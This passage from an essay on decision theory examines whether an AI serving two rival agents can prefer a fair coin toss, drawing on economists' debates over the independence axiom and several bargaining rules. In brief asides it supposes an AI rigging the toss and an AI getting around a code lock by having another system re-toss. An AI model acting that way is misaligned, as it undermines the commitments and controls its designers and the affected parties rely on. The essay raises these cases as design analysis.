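The AI must also be unable to influence the toss. With the original utilities and success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, its expected utility is 0.99 after heads and 0.98 after tails, so it will rig the toss to land heads if it can, and the staple agent's chance falls to zero. Independence also applies to the choice of coin, so a VNM-rational AI can't prefer a fair coin to both a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The designer can prevent rigging by tossing the coin before switching the AI on. But if it lands heads, the AI behaves exactly like one built only to make paperclips, so the parties could have got the same result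 by tossing a coin to decide which AI to build.

### A weighted sum with a floor

The no-harm constraint can also go into the AI directly. Let the AI maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but only over lotteries that keep each party at or above its baseline. Give the paperclip agent a weight of 2 and the staple agent a weight of 1. If the AI makes paperclips with probability $p$ and staples otherwise, the sum is

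$$2p + (1-p) = 1 + p.$$

Without the constraint, the AI would set $p = 1$. The staple agent's floor requires $1 - p \ge 0.3$, so the AI sets $p = 0.7$, and the sum is 1.7. The paperclip agent's floor is also 0.3 and makes no difference here.

A standard technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, replaces a constraint with a price. Add to the sum a number $\lambda$ times the amount by which the staple agent exceeds its floor:

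$$1 + p + \lambda\big((1-p) - 0.3\big).$$

Without any constraint, $p = 0.7$ is among the best choices here only if the terms in $p$ cancel, which happens at $\lambda = 1$. This value is the amount the weighted sum falls per unit increase in the floor. Raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.31 would lower $p$ to 0.69 and the sum to 1.69, a loss of 0.01.

The multiplier has the same effect as adding 1 to the staple agent's weight. Both effective weights are then 2, which brings back the tie, so a designer can't use the constraint to calculate better weights and then drop the constraint.

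While the constraint is in place, though, the AI adjusts the weights itself. With success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the multiplier is about 1.02. The effective weights are then in the ratio 0.98 to 0.99, which a designer would otherwise have had to work out by hand. The ratio also changes when the AI revises its estimates, which is an advantage over fixed weights.

The same need for randomness arises in constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one long-run quantity while keeping others within limits. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route, with 10 deliveries a day and 2 accidents a year, and a slow one, with 6 deliveries a day and no accidents. The limit is 1 accident a year. If the robot must always take the same route, it has to take the slow one. If it takes each route half the time, it averages 8 deliveries a day and stays within the limit. On a graph,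 the best permitted point is where the limit crosses the line between the two routes. The best point in Dai's example lies on an edge for the same reason. But the robot makes many trips, so it can get its average by alternating between routes, while the paperclip agent and the staple agent face a single draw for everything they want.

The constrained AI is not VNM-rational, because its designer gave up the independence axiom to keep the no-harm constraint. The AI ranks a 70% chance of paperclips above guaranteed paperclips, which the floor forbids, and above guaranteed staples, which would leave the paperclip agent with nothing.

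The result isn't especially fair either. The staple agent gets 0.3, the same as it would have got from the war, and the paperclip agent takes the whole gain from avoiding it. Weights of 51 and 49 give the same result as weights of 2 and 1. If the designer reverses them, $p$ jumps from 0.7 to 0.3 and the staple agent takes the whole gain. The floors limit how much a party can lose, but within those limits the AI still gives everything it can to the party with the larger weight. The designer could raise both floors to 0.5 to force a fair coin, but then the AI would have nothing left to maximise. The designer would then have chosen the fair point and handed it to the AI, which is the arrangement Dai objected to.

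### Trusting the coin, and the loser

The coin toss also has to be one that neither party can rig, since each would rather win. Two agents who don't trust each other can do this by each writing down 0 or 1, sealing it, and then opening both numbers. If the numbers match, the AI makes paperclips, and if they differ, it makes staples. An agent that picks its own number at random knows that the result is fair whatever the other one does, provided that nobody can read or change a sealed number. An agent that refuses to open its number has to count as the loser, because otherwise it could wait to see the other number and back out if it had lost.

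It is harder to make the loser accept the result. Before the toss, the staple agent expects 0.5 and has good reason to cooperate. After heads, it expects nothing from the agreement but would have a 30% chance of winning a war, so it will fight if it still can. The paperclip agent knows this and may prepare for war before the toss, which makes the agreement worth less to both. Promising beforehand to accept the result doesn't help unless something enforces the promise.

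The order of events therefore matters. In the version suggested by the reader of Dai's 2008 post, the two AIs hand over their power before they toss, so the loser has nothing left to fight with. Someone or something else must then hold that power until the coin lands. A weighted-sum AI is unsuitable, because even an exact tie gives it no reason to go through with the toss. The parties need a holder that carries out the agreement whether or not the toss scores best, such as a simple machine that both of them have watched being built. Dai's objection therefore has a practical side, because the arrangement's fairness depends during this period on something that is not maximising a weighted sum.

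The parties needn't toss at the beginning. Rosenschein, a computer scientist who has studied negotiation between automated agents, finds that even agents in fundamental conflict may agree to cooperate up to a point. Paperclips and staples both need metal, energy and factories, so the two agents could produce these together and toss only when their plans diverge. Neither has a reason to sabotage the work while the result is unknown. A late toss gives them more time to cooperate, but it also increases what the winner gets, so both must have lost the power to seize it by then.

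The winner of a coin toss might also owe the loser something. In *The Mad Scientist Decision Problem*, a scientist named Alice tosses a coin to decide whether to start a friendly AI or one that wants paperclips. The two are identical except for their goals. The coin lands heads, so she starts the friendly AI, which learns about the toss some years later. The problem is whether it should then give something to the unstarted paperclip AI. One commenter answered that of course it should, provided that each AI knows the other's source code. If each can predict that the other would have shared after winning, both may do better on average by sharing.

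Whether both agents can gain from sharing depends on the shape of the frontier. Two agents with all-or-nothing goals that each need most of the universe can't usefully share it. But suppose a share $s$ of the universe is worth $\sqrt{s}$ to the friendly AI, which has diminishing returns, and $s$ to the paperclip AI. If the winner of the toss takes everything, each AI's expected value is 0.5. If the friendly AI instead gets 45% of the universe and the paperclip AI gets 55%, however the coin lands, the values are about 0.67 and 0.55, so both would have agreed to this division before the toss. Once the friendly AI has won, though, it would be giving up more than half the universe under an agreement that nobody made. An AI that considers only what it can still gain will refuse. Alice could have avoided this problem by building one AI that gives the friendly AI's goal about 1.34 times the weight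 of the paperclip AI's. That AI would choose the same division as its single best option, without a coin toss.

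## Is it irrational to prefer a fair lottery to each of its outcomes?

An AI that preferred a fair coin toss to both certain paperclips and certain staples would violate the independence axiom. Its builders could get a fair result without that preference by tossing the coin before building the AI, or by writing the coin toss into its goals. But the preference may not be irrational. Economists had been arguing about it for some fifty years before Dai's first post, in cases where a government or a parent has to choose between people with equal claims.

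### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, replied to Harsanyi in a comment of two pages. A government has one indivisible good and two citizens, A and B, who are alike in every relevant way. It can toss a fair coin for the good or simply give it to A. The citizens' utilities are:

| | Heads | Tails |
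|---|---|---|
| Fair policy | A 1, B 0 | A 0, B 1 |
| Unfair policy | A 1, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |

With equal weights, the utilities sum to 1 in all four cells, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent between the policies. Diamond thought the government should prefer the fair one, because it gives B a "fair shake". He concluded that someone who chooses for society shouldn't have to satisfy the expected utility axioms.

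The case for indifference is that one citizen gets the good and the other doesn't, whichever policy the government adopts. But people hold lotteries for military service and other burdens, and tend to think it matters that they do. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) recalls the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots. One of the judge's reasons was that lots guard against partiality. A VNM-rational government can accept that reason, since a lottery may produce better results than biased officials would. Diamond's example is harder for Harsanyi because the government in it is already impartial.

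Rejecting independence is not quite enough to defend Diamond's preference. Mongin and Pivato derive the government's indifference from a much weaker principle, that two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however the coin lands. On heads, the two policies have the same result. On tails, one gives the good to B and the other to A, which the government considers equally good. Anyone who still prefers the fair policy has to say that its value doesn't depend only on how good its result is in each case.

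Diamond's objection is also compelling only if we can compare A's level of utility with B's, as Amartya Sen noted early on. Dai's version doesn't need this comparison. Its no-harm constraint compares each agent's expected utility only with that agent's own baseline. This rules out making paperclips for certain or staples for certain, but the fair coin is acceptable to both agents even if nobody can say whose loss would be greater.

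### Harsanyi's reply

In *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1975) thought that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, since anyone who chooses for society should meet the standards that apply to a rational individual. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is a reason to doubt that those are the right standards.

Harsanyi also had a better argument. Before the government tosses a coin, it was already a matter of chance who was born as A and who as B. Harsanyi asked why, if chance can make an allocation fair, an official lottery is fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". He pointed out that hardly anyone would want the state to redistribute people's genes by lot, even if it could.

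Epstein and Segal agree that the state shouldn't redistribute genes, but for a different reason. The genetic lottery has already taken place, so people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, and a second lottery would be unfair to those who did well in the first. A utilitarian can't give this reason, because a utilitarian is indifferent to any redistribution that leaves the sum of utilities unchanged. Epstein and Segal also give a more disturbing example, in which surgeons can exchange organs between people at no cost or risk. The state could then pick a healthy person at random and force them to swap organs with a patient whose organ is failing. One person is ill either way, so a utilitarian is again indifferent, but most of us would be appalled.

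Harsanyi's argument doesn't help much when an AI serves parties who already know what they want. It would justify an AI that always made paperclips, on the grounds that the staple agent might have come into existence wanting paperclips instead. But the staple agent has a 30% chance of winning a war, and it has no reason to give that up because of a draw that took place before it existed.

### How little concern for fairness is enough?

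Diamond's government is exactly indifferent between the two citizens, but Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, found a conflict that doesn't require indifference. They consider a person, "me", who ranks pairs of payoffs (mine first, then yours) and fair coin flips between two such pairs. They assume that I can compare all of these. Their version of independence covers only fair coins. If I like one pair at least as much as another, then I like a coin flip between the first pair and any third pair at least as much as a coin flip between the second pair and that same third pair.

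In Fudenberg and Levine's example, I like (8, 5), which gives me 8 and you 5, at least as much as (7, 7), so I wouldn't give up 1 to raise your payoff by 2. Now suppose I choose which of these we get if a coin lands tails, while heads gives me 1,000 and you nothing. I might then think that you should do better on tails, and strictly prefer the coin flip that includes (7, 7). Fudenberg and Levine call this ex ante fairness for you. It requires only one case where I refuse a sacrifice under certainty but make it when the other side of the coin leaves you worse off. A mirror-image condition describes fairness for me.

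The proof is short because the two flips share everything but their results on tails. From $(8,5) \succsim (7,7)$, independence gives

$$\tfrac12(1000,0) + \tfrac12(8,5) \;\succsim\; \tfrac12(1000,0) + \tfrac12(7,7),$$

and ex ante fairness says the opposite. So no preferences can satisfy both conditions. The chooser here is one of the two recipients, but the proof makes no use of that, and we can just as well read the pairs as payoffs to two parties and the ranking as an AI's. Nor is it enough to abandon expected utility theory. Fudenberg and Levine note that prospect theory, a well-known psychological alternative to it, leaves a probability of one half undistorted and so satisfies their version of independence.

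The result matters in practice when extending a formula for scoring outcomes to lotteries. For example, the formula $\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{y}$ favours equal payoffs. If the AI scores each outcome and then averages the scores, both of Diamond's policies score 1. If it averages each citizen's payoff first and then applies the formula, the fair policy scores $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5}$, about 1.41, and the unfair one still scores 1. Only the second method favours the fair policy, and it violates independence.

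Averaging first has a drawback for egalitarians, though. Many people would rather have a coin toss that gives both of us 1 or both of us 0 than one that gives 1 to one of us and 0 to the other. Fudenberg and Levine prove that no transitive preferences can combine this taste with two natural conditions. One is that how I rank gambles over my own payoff doesn't depend on which side of the coin you win on. The other is that swapping heads and tails throughout a gamble makes no difference.

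Suppose I prefer (0, 0) on heads and (1, 1) on tails to (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Your payoff, the second number in each pair, is 0 on heads and 1 on tails in both gambles. Swapping your heads and tails payoffs in both gambles shouldn't change my preference, so I prefer (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails to (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. But these are the original gambles with heads and tails swapped, and I now rank them in the opposite order. An AI that respects Pareto indifference can't have this preference, just as Harsanyi's observer couldn't prefer the shared toss of fruit to the split one. It can care about equality in the parties' chances but not in their results.

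### Why not toss again?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a version of the problem in which a mother has one gift and two children. She prefers deciding by a random draw to giving the gift directly to either child. Machina considered this preference rationally defensible, although no expected utility function can represent it.

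The usual argument against her is that she would never stop tossing. Suppose she tosses a coin and it lands in favour of the older child. She can then hand over the gift or toss again. If she prefers a toss to giving the gift to the older child, she tosses again, and after the second toss she has the same reason for a third, so the children never get the gift. If each new toss costs a dollar and she values it at more than that, then after ten new tosses she is ten dollars poorer and still has the gift.

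A mother who foresaw this might give the gift and the coin to a neighbour, with instructions to toss once. That works, but she would owe the neighbour at least a favour for protecting her against her own later choices, and a VNM-rational mother would never need that protection.

Epstein and Segal show what the argument assumes. Let $q$ be what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, which had probability $\alpha$. Let $r$ and $s$ be the options that remain, and write $\succ^*$ for the mother's preferences after the toss. She might ignore the past and use the preferences she would have had without any toss:

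$$r \succ^* s \iff r \succ s.$$

Or she might keep to her plan and choose whatever she would have chosen beforehand for this situation:

$$r \succ^* s \iff \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r \;\succ\; \alpha q + (1-\alpha) s.$$

If she does both, then $r \succ s$ exactly when the mixture containing $r$ is better than the mixture containing $s$, which is the independence axiom. So a critic who expects the mother both to ignore the past and to keep to her plans has already assumed the axiom in dispute. Since she violates independence, she cannot do both, and the toss-again argument works against her only if she ignores the past.

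The mother shouldn't toss again after the older child wins. If she gives the gift to the winner of a single toss, each child has an even chance. If she plans to toss once more whenever the older child wins the first toss, the older child's chance falls to a quarter and the younger child's rises to three quarters. She wanted even chances, so the second plan is worse by her own standard. Once the older child has won, the younger child has already had a fair chance at the gift, so their claims are no longer equal.

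A plan to toss twice whoever wins the first toss, and count only the second, would be just as fair as a single toss. So whether the mother should toss again after the older child wins depends on whether she would have done so had the younger child won. People reason this way when they object that a loser who demands a rematch wouldn't have offered one after winning.

### When ignoring the past hurts everyone

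A footnote in Epstein and Segal gives a more realistic example than endless coin tossing. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and zero, one and two units of money are worth 0, 2 and 3 respectively. The planner maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities, which is Nash's rule with a baseline of zero for each.

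The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then $5 + 2 = 7$, and the product is 49. Suppose person 1 wins the health, and the planner applies the same rule again before handing out the money. An equal split would now give utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to person 2 would give 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so the planner changes the plan and compensates the loser.

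Both people would have objected to this before the toss. If the planner always gives the money to whoever loses, each person expects only $5 + 1.5 = 6.5$ instead of 7, so trying to be fair at every stage makes both of them worse off.

A planner who keeps to the plan has to value the two people's utilities differently after the toss. For the case in which person 1 wins, Epstein and Segal calculate that the planner should maximise

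$$u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2.$$

The equal split scores 172 by this formula, and giving all the money to the loser scores 156. The added terms reflect what each person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Person 2 would have had 12, and so counts for less now. An impartial planner who wants to give both people an expected 7 has to make an adjustment like this, although it is uncomfortable to tell an unhealthy person that they count for less because they might have been healthy.

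A similar dispute concerns people who won't assign exact probabilities to uncertain events, and who also seem unable to stick to their plans. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments formalise consistency over time wrongly, and that a correct formalisation removes the conflict. So departures from expected utility may not all lead to incoherent behaviour over time.

### Could an AI keep to its plan?

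This should be easier in one respect for an AI than for a parent facing a disappointed child. A commenter in *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?* notes that people who design an AI before a coin lands can make a binding commitment simply by writing code.

It matters what kind of code they write. Suppose the AI would like to toss again after heads, and a lock in its program prevents it. The AI then has a reason to get around the lock, perhaps by asking another system to do the tossing. Epstein and Segal's approach avoids this, because it changes what the AI wants after the toss. Take an AI that applies Nash's rule to the paperclip agent and the staple agent, with baselines of 0.3. It has planned to make staples on tails, and the coin has landed heads. If it now makes paperclips with probability $p$, the agents' chances, judged from before the toss,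 are $p/2$ and $1 - p/2$, and the product of their gains is

$$\left(\tfrac{p}{2} - 0.3\right)\left(0.7 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right).$$

This is largest at $p = 1$, so the AI wants to make paperclips and has no obstacle to work around. If the same AI didn't remember the toss, it would choose $p = 0.5$ and toss another coin. The no-harm constraint must also take the earlier toss into account. If it were applied afresh after heads, it would forbid the AI to make paperclips, since that leaves the staple agent below 0.3.

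An AI like this depends on its records. Two copies with the same goals and options will act differently if their histories differ, and a copy that loses its history may toss the coin again. If the AI hands its work to a successor, it also has to hand over its history, including what it would have done in situations that never arose.

The designer must also decide when the history begins. Epstein and Segal leave this open, though it makes a large difference. They imagine two people who differ only in eye colour, one of whom must go to war. If a rule that the green-eyed person goes was in force before either was born, then each had, in a sense, an even chance of escaping. An AI whose history starts before birth could follow this rule and still claim to be fair. For parties who bargain over an AI, the natural starting point is when they agree, because that is when they compare their prospects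 with the baseline. Earlier luck then matters only through its effect on what each would get without the AI.

A harder problem is that nobody can plan for every coin toss in advance. In the thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a coin and then asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have given you $10,000, provided that you were the sort of person who would pay now. You had never heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't commit to paying in advance. Someone who keeps only the plans they actually made will refuse, while someone who does what they would have planned to do will pay, because an even chance of $10,000 is worth much more than an even chance of losing $100.

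To be fair in situations its designers didn't foresee, an AI needs the second disposition. It must honour the chances it would have given the parties, even though it never promised them anything. This seems possible to build, but it requires much more than a binding commitment. The AI must work out what it would have planned before it knew how the coin landed, and each party must trust its answer when the result favours someone else.

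### Describing the outcomes more finely

One can also defend the mother by accepting independence and arguing that she does not violate it. "The older child got the gift after a fair toss" and "the older child was simply given the gift" may be different outcomes. Suppose the mother values either child getting the gift at 1 if a fair toss decided it and at 0.9 otherwise. The toss is then worth 1, and giving the gift directly is worth 0.9. She prefers the toss to giving the gift directly to either child, but neither direct gift is a possible result of the toss, so she does not prefer the toss to either of its outcomes. She also has no reason to toss again, because handing the gift to the winner is already worth 1.

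The philosopher John Broome, the best-known defender of this reply, holds that unfair treatment itself harms the person who suffers it. A LessWrong contributor argued for a similar view in 2012 with the example of a parent who has two children and one old car to give away. If only the chances mattered, the parent would have to be indifferent between tossing a coin and asking the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which child had behaved better, as long as the teacher seemed equally likely to name either child. A parent who objects to asking the teacher cares about how the decision is made, which is a fact about the world and belongs in the description of the outcome.

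Unlike this parent, Dai's two agents don't care about the procedure itself. The staple agent wants a good enough chance of staples, so it would accept the teacher's verdict as readily as a coin toss, provided that nobody could predict or influence it. Redescribing the outcomes makes sense of a parent who values fair procedures, but it doesn't by itself give an AI any reason to protect the staple agent's chances.

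The reply may also justify too much. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. We can remove the cycle by saying that an apple chosen over a banana is a different outcome from an apple turned down for a cherry. If we may always split outcomes like this, no behaviour can violate the axioms, and knowing that an AI is VNM-rational doesn't help us predict what it will do.

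Broome's answer is to allow a distinction between two outcomes only when it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. Having turned down a cherry is not much of a reason to value an apple differently, but having denied someone a fair chance might be a reason to value an outcome differently. The LessWrong contributor allowed people to care about anything, but pointed out that they don't care about many things, such as the exact arrangement of atoms in the sun. Both answers let the axioms rule out some preferences again. Under Broome's answer, however, we have to decide whether fairness is a good reason for a preference before we can apply the axioms, so the axioms can't settle the dispute between Diamond and Harsanyi. An AI's designer can at least decide in advance which features of outcomes are relevant, and the axioms then constrain everything the AI does with those features.

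A more technical problem is that the VNM axioms require preferences over every lottery, including one that yields "the older child won a fair toss" with probability 1. That lottery is impossible, because if the toss was fair, the older child might have lost. The AI will never face that choice, but VNM utilities get their meaning from choices between gambles, and some of these gambles are self-contradictory. *Fairness and risk attitudes* concedes that Diamond's point requires careful distinctions between outcomes, but leaves open whether anyone can draw them without contradiction.

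An AI that relies on this reply may also violate the Pareto principle. Suppose a properly supervised draw would delay the car by a month, and both children would rather have the teacher decide today. Each thinks the teacher is equally likely to favour either of them. A parent who values a proper draw enough will insist on it against both children's wishes. An AI with a preference for fair procedures that the parties don't share will sometimes do the same because, as AlexMennen argues, any preference of the AI's own can outweigh a small gain for everybody.

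This doesn't happen if the parties care about being treated fairly, because their utility functions then include that concern. Suppose two people each value getting the good at 1, losing a fair toss at 0.1, and being passed over without a toss at 0. A fair toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.55. With weights $a$ and $b$, a direct award to the first person scores $a$ and the toss scores $0.55(a+b)$, so the toss wins when $a/b$ is below 11/9. Similarly, the toss beats a direct award to the second person when $a/b$ is above 9/11. Between those limits, a weighted-sum AI strictly prefers the toss to either direct award, much as it would prefer a compromise such as the wire hooks if they were worth 0.55 to both agents.

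Real people often resent being passed over more than they resent bad luck, so this may be a common way for the conflict to disappear. If no draw can be held, however, the same AI still ranks a direct award above a war in which each person has a 30% chance of winning. And for parties like the paperclip agent and the staple agent, who don't mind how they lose, the toss is worth exactly 0.5 to each, so it again ties with a direct award.

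## Which rules give up an axiom, and what do they cost?

If the parties don't mind how they lose, as with the paperclip agent and the staple agent, an AI that prefers the fair coin has to give up a VNM axiom. Economists and philosophers have developed several rules that do this. The main ones all pick the fair coin in Dai's 2013 example, but they give different answers when one agent is stronger than the other. They can also go wrong when the AI has to choose more than once.

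### Four rules and two baselines

If the AI makes paperclips with probability $p$, the paperclip agent's expected utility is $u_1 = p$ and the staple agent's is $u_2 = 1-p$. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains over the baseline, among lotteries that leave neither agent below it. In 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed a related rule, geometric rationality, which maximizes the product of the expected utilities themselves. Maximin maximizes the smaller expected utility. Epstein and Segal derived a quadratic rule, whose simplest version has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the less weight the AI gives to equal chances.

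| Rule | What the AI maximises | Chance of paperclips, baseline (0.3, 0.3) | Chance of paperclips, baseline (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | $(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$ | 50% | 70% |
| Geometric rationality | $u_1u_2$ | 50% | 50% |
| Maximin | the smaller of $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 50% | 50% |
| Quadratic rule | $\lambda(u_1^2+u_2^2)+2u_1u_2$ | 50% | 50% |

With the second baseline, a war would give the paperclip agent a 60% chance of success and the staple agent a 20% chance. Nash's rule splits the remaining 20% equally, so the agents get 0.7 and 0.3. The other three rules still prescribe a fair coin toss, which gives the paperclip agent 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would get by fighting.

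So an AI can give both agents equal chances and still harm one of them. The weighted sum with a floor harmed neither agent but gave one of them the whole gain from peace, so fairness and no harm are separate requirements. Nash's rule meets the second because its formula includes the baseline, so every dispute about how to set the baseline also applies to the rule. An altruist may think that the paperclip agent's better army shouldn't earn it anything, and may prefer one of the other three rules. A bargainer can't use them here, because the paperclip agent won't agree to them.

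All four rules stay close to an even split when the agents' chances of success differ slightly, whereas a weighted sum can give everything to one agent. With success probabilities of 0.99 for paperclips and 0.98 for staples, and a baseline of (0.3, 0.3), Nash's rule sets $p$ at about 0.498, geometric rationality at 0.5 and maximin at about 0.497. The quadratic rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ sets it at about 0.505, and leaves the staple agent with nothing only when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.99.

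The rules differ more without the coin. If the baseline is (0.3, 0.3) and the only options are paperclips, staples and war, the product of the two utilities is 0.09 for war and 0 for either victory, so geometric rationality chooses war, as do maximin and Nash's rule. Under the quadratic rule, war scores $0.18(1+\lambda)$ and a victory scores $\lambda$, so the rule chooses war only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.22. An AI with $\lambda = 0.5$ would toss the coin if it had one, but would otherwise choose a victory that leaves one agent with a utility of 0.

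The rules also depend on the utility scales in different ways. Geometric rationality compares products of utilities. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product, so the best option stays the same, but adding a constant to them can change the choice. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each party. Adding a constant doesn't affect the choice made by a weighted sum, but doubling a party's utilities doubles that party's influence. Neither change affects Nash's rule, because it measures utilities from a baseline that moves with the scale. Maximin needs scales on which the parties' levels can be compared.

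### A couple choosing a city

In its general form, geometric rationality gives each party a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores a lottery $L$ by

$$G(L) = U_1(L)^{w_1}\,U_2(L)^{w_2}\cdots U_n(L)^{w_n},$$

where every utility lies between 0 and 1. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, an online essay, builds up the idea from small pieces for readers who found Garrabrant's own account hard to follow. The order of the steps matters. The AI first averages each party's utility over the possible outcomes and then multiplies across parties. If it multiplied first, each result of the coin toss would score zero, and so would the toss. An AI that puts all the weight on one utility function is VNM-rational in the ordinary way, so Garrabrant's definition is a weaker standard than the VNM axioms.

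In Dai's example, an agent's chance under this rule equals its weight. Weights of 51 and 49 give chances of 51% and 49%, whereas a weighted-sum AI with the same weights would give the staple agent nothing. When the paperclip agent is stronger and the baseline is (0.6, 0.2), giving that agent any weight between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves neither agent worse off, but the designer has to know the baseline to choose the weight.

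Garrabrant's case against independence concerns a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as a single agent. They are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like best of all and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his story:

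| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If California is unavailable, the couple choose Boston over Atlanta. (If they were willing to draw lots, a 25% chance of Atlanta would be better still, at about 0.156.) Now suppose the California offer has an 80% chance of coming, and they must decide where to go if it doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob expects $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.84$ and Alice expects $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, for a product of 0.252. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 0.92 and 0.25, for a product of 0.230, so they choose Atlanta. Mixing the same chance of California into both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence. With these utilities, the reversal happens whenever the chance of the offer is above 25%.

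The standard objection to such a couple is that a trader can take their money. If they choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback and the offer doesn't come, a trader can offer to swap Atlanta for Boston for a penny. If they now prefer Boston, they pay, and they end up with a plan they could have had for free. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to swap. Bob did very well in the worlds where the offer came, so he can take a loss in this one, and the couple still give weight to those worlds after learning that they aren't in one. Garrabrant extends this to plans they never made. If they had accepted the job and the offer was then withdrawn, they would work out which fallback they would have chosen beforehand, and go to Atlanta.

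Some of Garrabrant's readers thought the couple could get what they want without giving up independence. One suggestion was to make their joint utility depend on the event, so that Bob's utilities count if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. The couple then go to California or Atlanta and are VNM-rational, but they can pass up a plan they would both prefer, as can an AI whose goals depend on a coin. Suppose a second place in California is worth 0.99 to Bob and 0.5 to Alice. The couple ignore it, since only Bob's utilities count there, and they expect 0.84 and 0.3 as before. If they chose it and made Boston the fallback, Bob would expect about 0.91 and Alice 0.45.

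Another reader suggested that if the offer doesn't come, the couple could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice. If he can transfer 0.3 of utility to her, they end up with 0.3 and 0.55, more than the 0.2 and 0.5 they would get in Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. He had picked a large, lifelong decision because full compensation for it may be impossible. It may also be impossible to fully compensate the paperclip agent, which has no use for anything except most of the universe.

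### One choice at a time

The discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* includes an example against maximin. An AI faces one of two equally likely choices, each between a compromise worth 1 to both parties and an option worth 4 to one party and 0 to the other. The party that gets 4 is party 1 in the first choice and party 2 in the second. Applying maximin to each choice as it arises gives each party 1, while maximizing the plain sum gives each an expected 2.

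But an AI can also apply maximin to whole plans, using what each party expects before anyone knows which choice will come up:

| Plan | Party 1 | Party 2 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise in both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compromise only in the first | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Compromise only in the second | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never compromise | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Maximin now picks the last plan, which avoids the loss, but the AI has to stick to that plan. If the first choice comes up, it must leave party 2 with nothing, even though it could still give both parties 1.

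Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, found the same trouble in a large family of rules. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They put each person's well-being $v_i$ through a function $f$ that rises more and more slowly, and then add up the results. When the outcome is uncertain, they can apply $f$ either to final results or to expectations:

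$$\text{ex post: } \sum_s P(s)\sum_i f\big(v_i(s)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ex ante: } \sum_i f\Big(\sum_s P(s)\,v_i(s)\Big).$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability of each possible state of the world $s$. If $f$ is the logarithm, the ex ante version ranks options exactly as geometric rationality does with equal weights, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. (Gustafsson's theorem concerns well-being and not VNM utility, but the arithmetic is the same.)

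The ex post version can go against everyone's interests in a single choice. Suppose Alice is the only person affected and can have either 1 for certain or a fair coin toss between 1.5 and 0.6. Her expected value from the toss is 1.05, but the ex post rule with the logarithm rejects it. The ex ante rule accepts it, which prioritarians have seen as its great advantage.

In Gustafsson's example, the coin lands before the choice, which removes this advantage. After heads, the AI can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.5 and Bob 0.6. After tails, it can give them 1 each, or give Bob 1.5 and Alice 0.6. The product is 1 for the equal option and 0.9 for the unequal one, so an AI that maximizes the product takes the equal option however the coin lands. Each person therefore expects 1, but would have expected 1.05 if the AI had planned to take the unequal option in either case. Gustafsson proves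 that every strictly concave $f$ has a case like this, and that foreseeing the problem doesn't help an AI that still makes each choice afresh.

An AI can avoid the problem by judging whole plans from some fixed moment and then keeping to the best plan. Gustafsson raises two objections. First, any choice of moment looks arbitrary. If the moment is each decision-maker's first choice, the problem returns when one person decides after heads and another after tails. If it is the beginning of time, many people had no definite expected well-being then, because they might never have existed. Second, after heads the AI knowingly gives Alice 1.5 and Bob 0.6 when it could have given them 1 each, which a rule meant to favour the worse off should not do.

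Both objections are serious for a prioritarian, but they have less force against parties who are bargaining over an AI. The date of their agreement fixes the starting point, and they claimed only that each of them should expect to do well enough to sign, not that a benefit matters more when it goes to whoever is worse off. However, two AIs that each follow the rule would also need to share a starting point.

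Even bargainers may disagree about whether to apply the rule before or after they learn which problem they face. Myerson also proved that a rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian if it is Pareto-optimal, doesn't change its choice when a rejected option disappears, and meets a concavity condition. That condition is roughly that nobody loses when the group applies the rule before learning which problem it faces. Nash's rule meets the first two conditions but is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so it fails the third.

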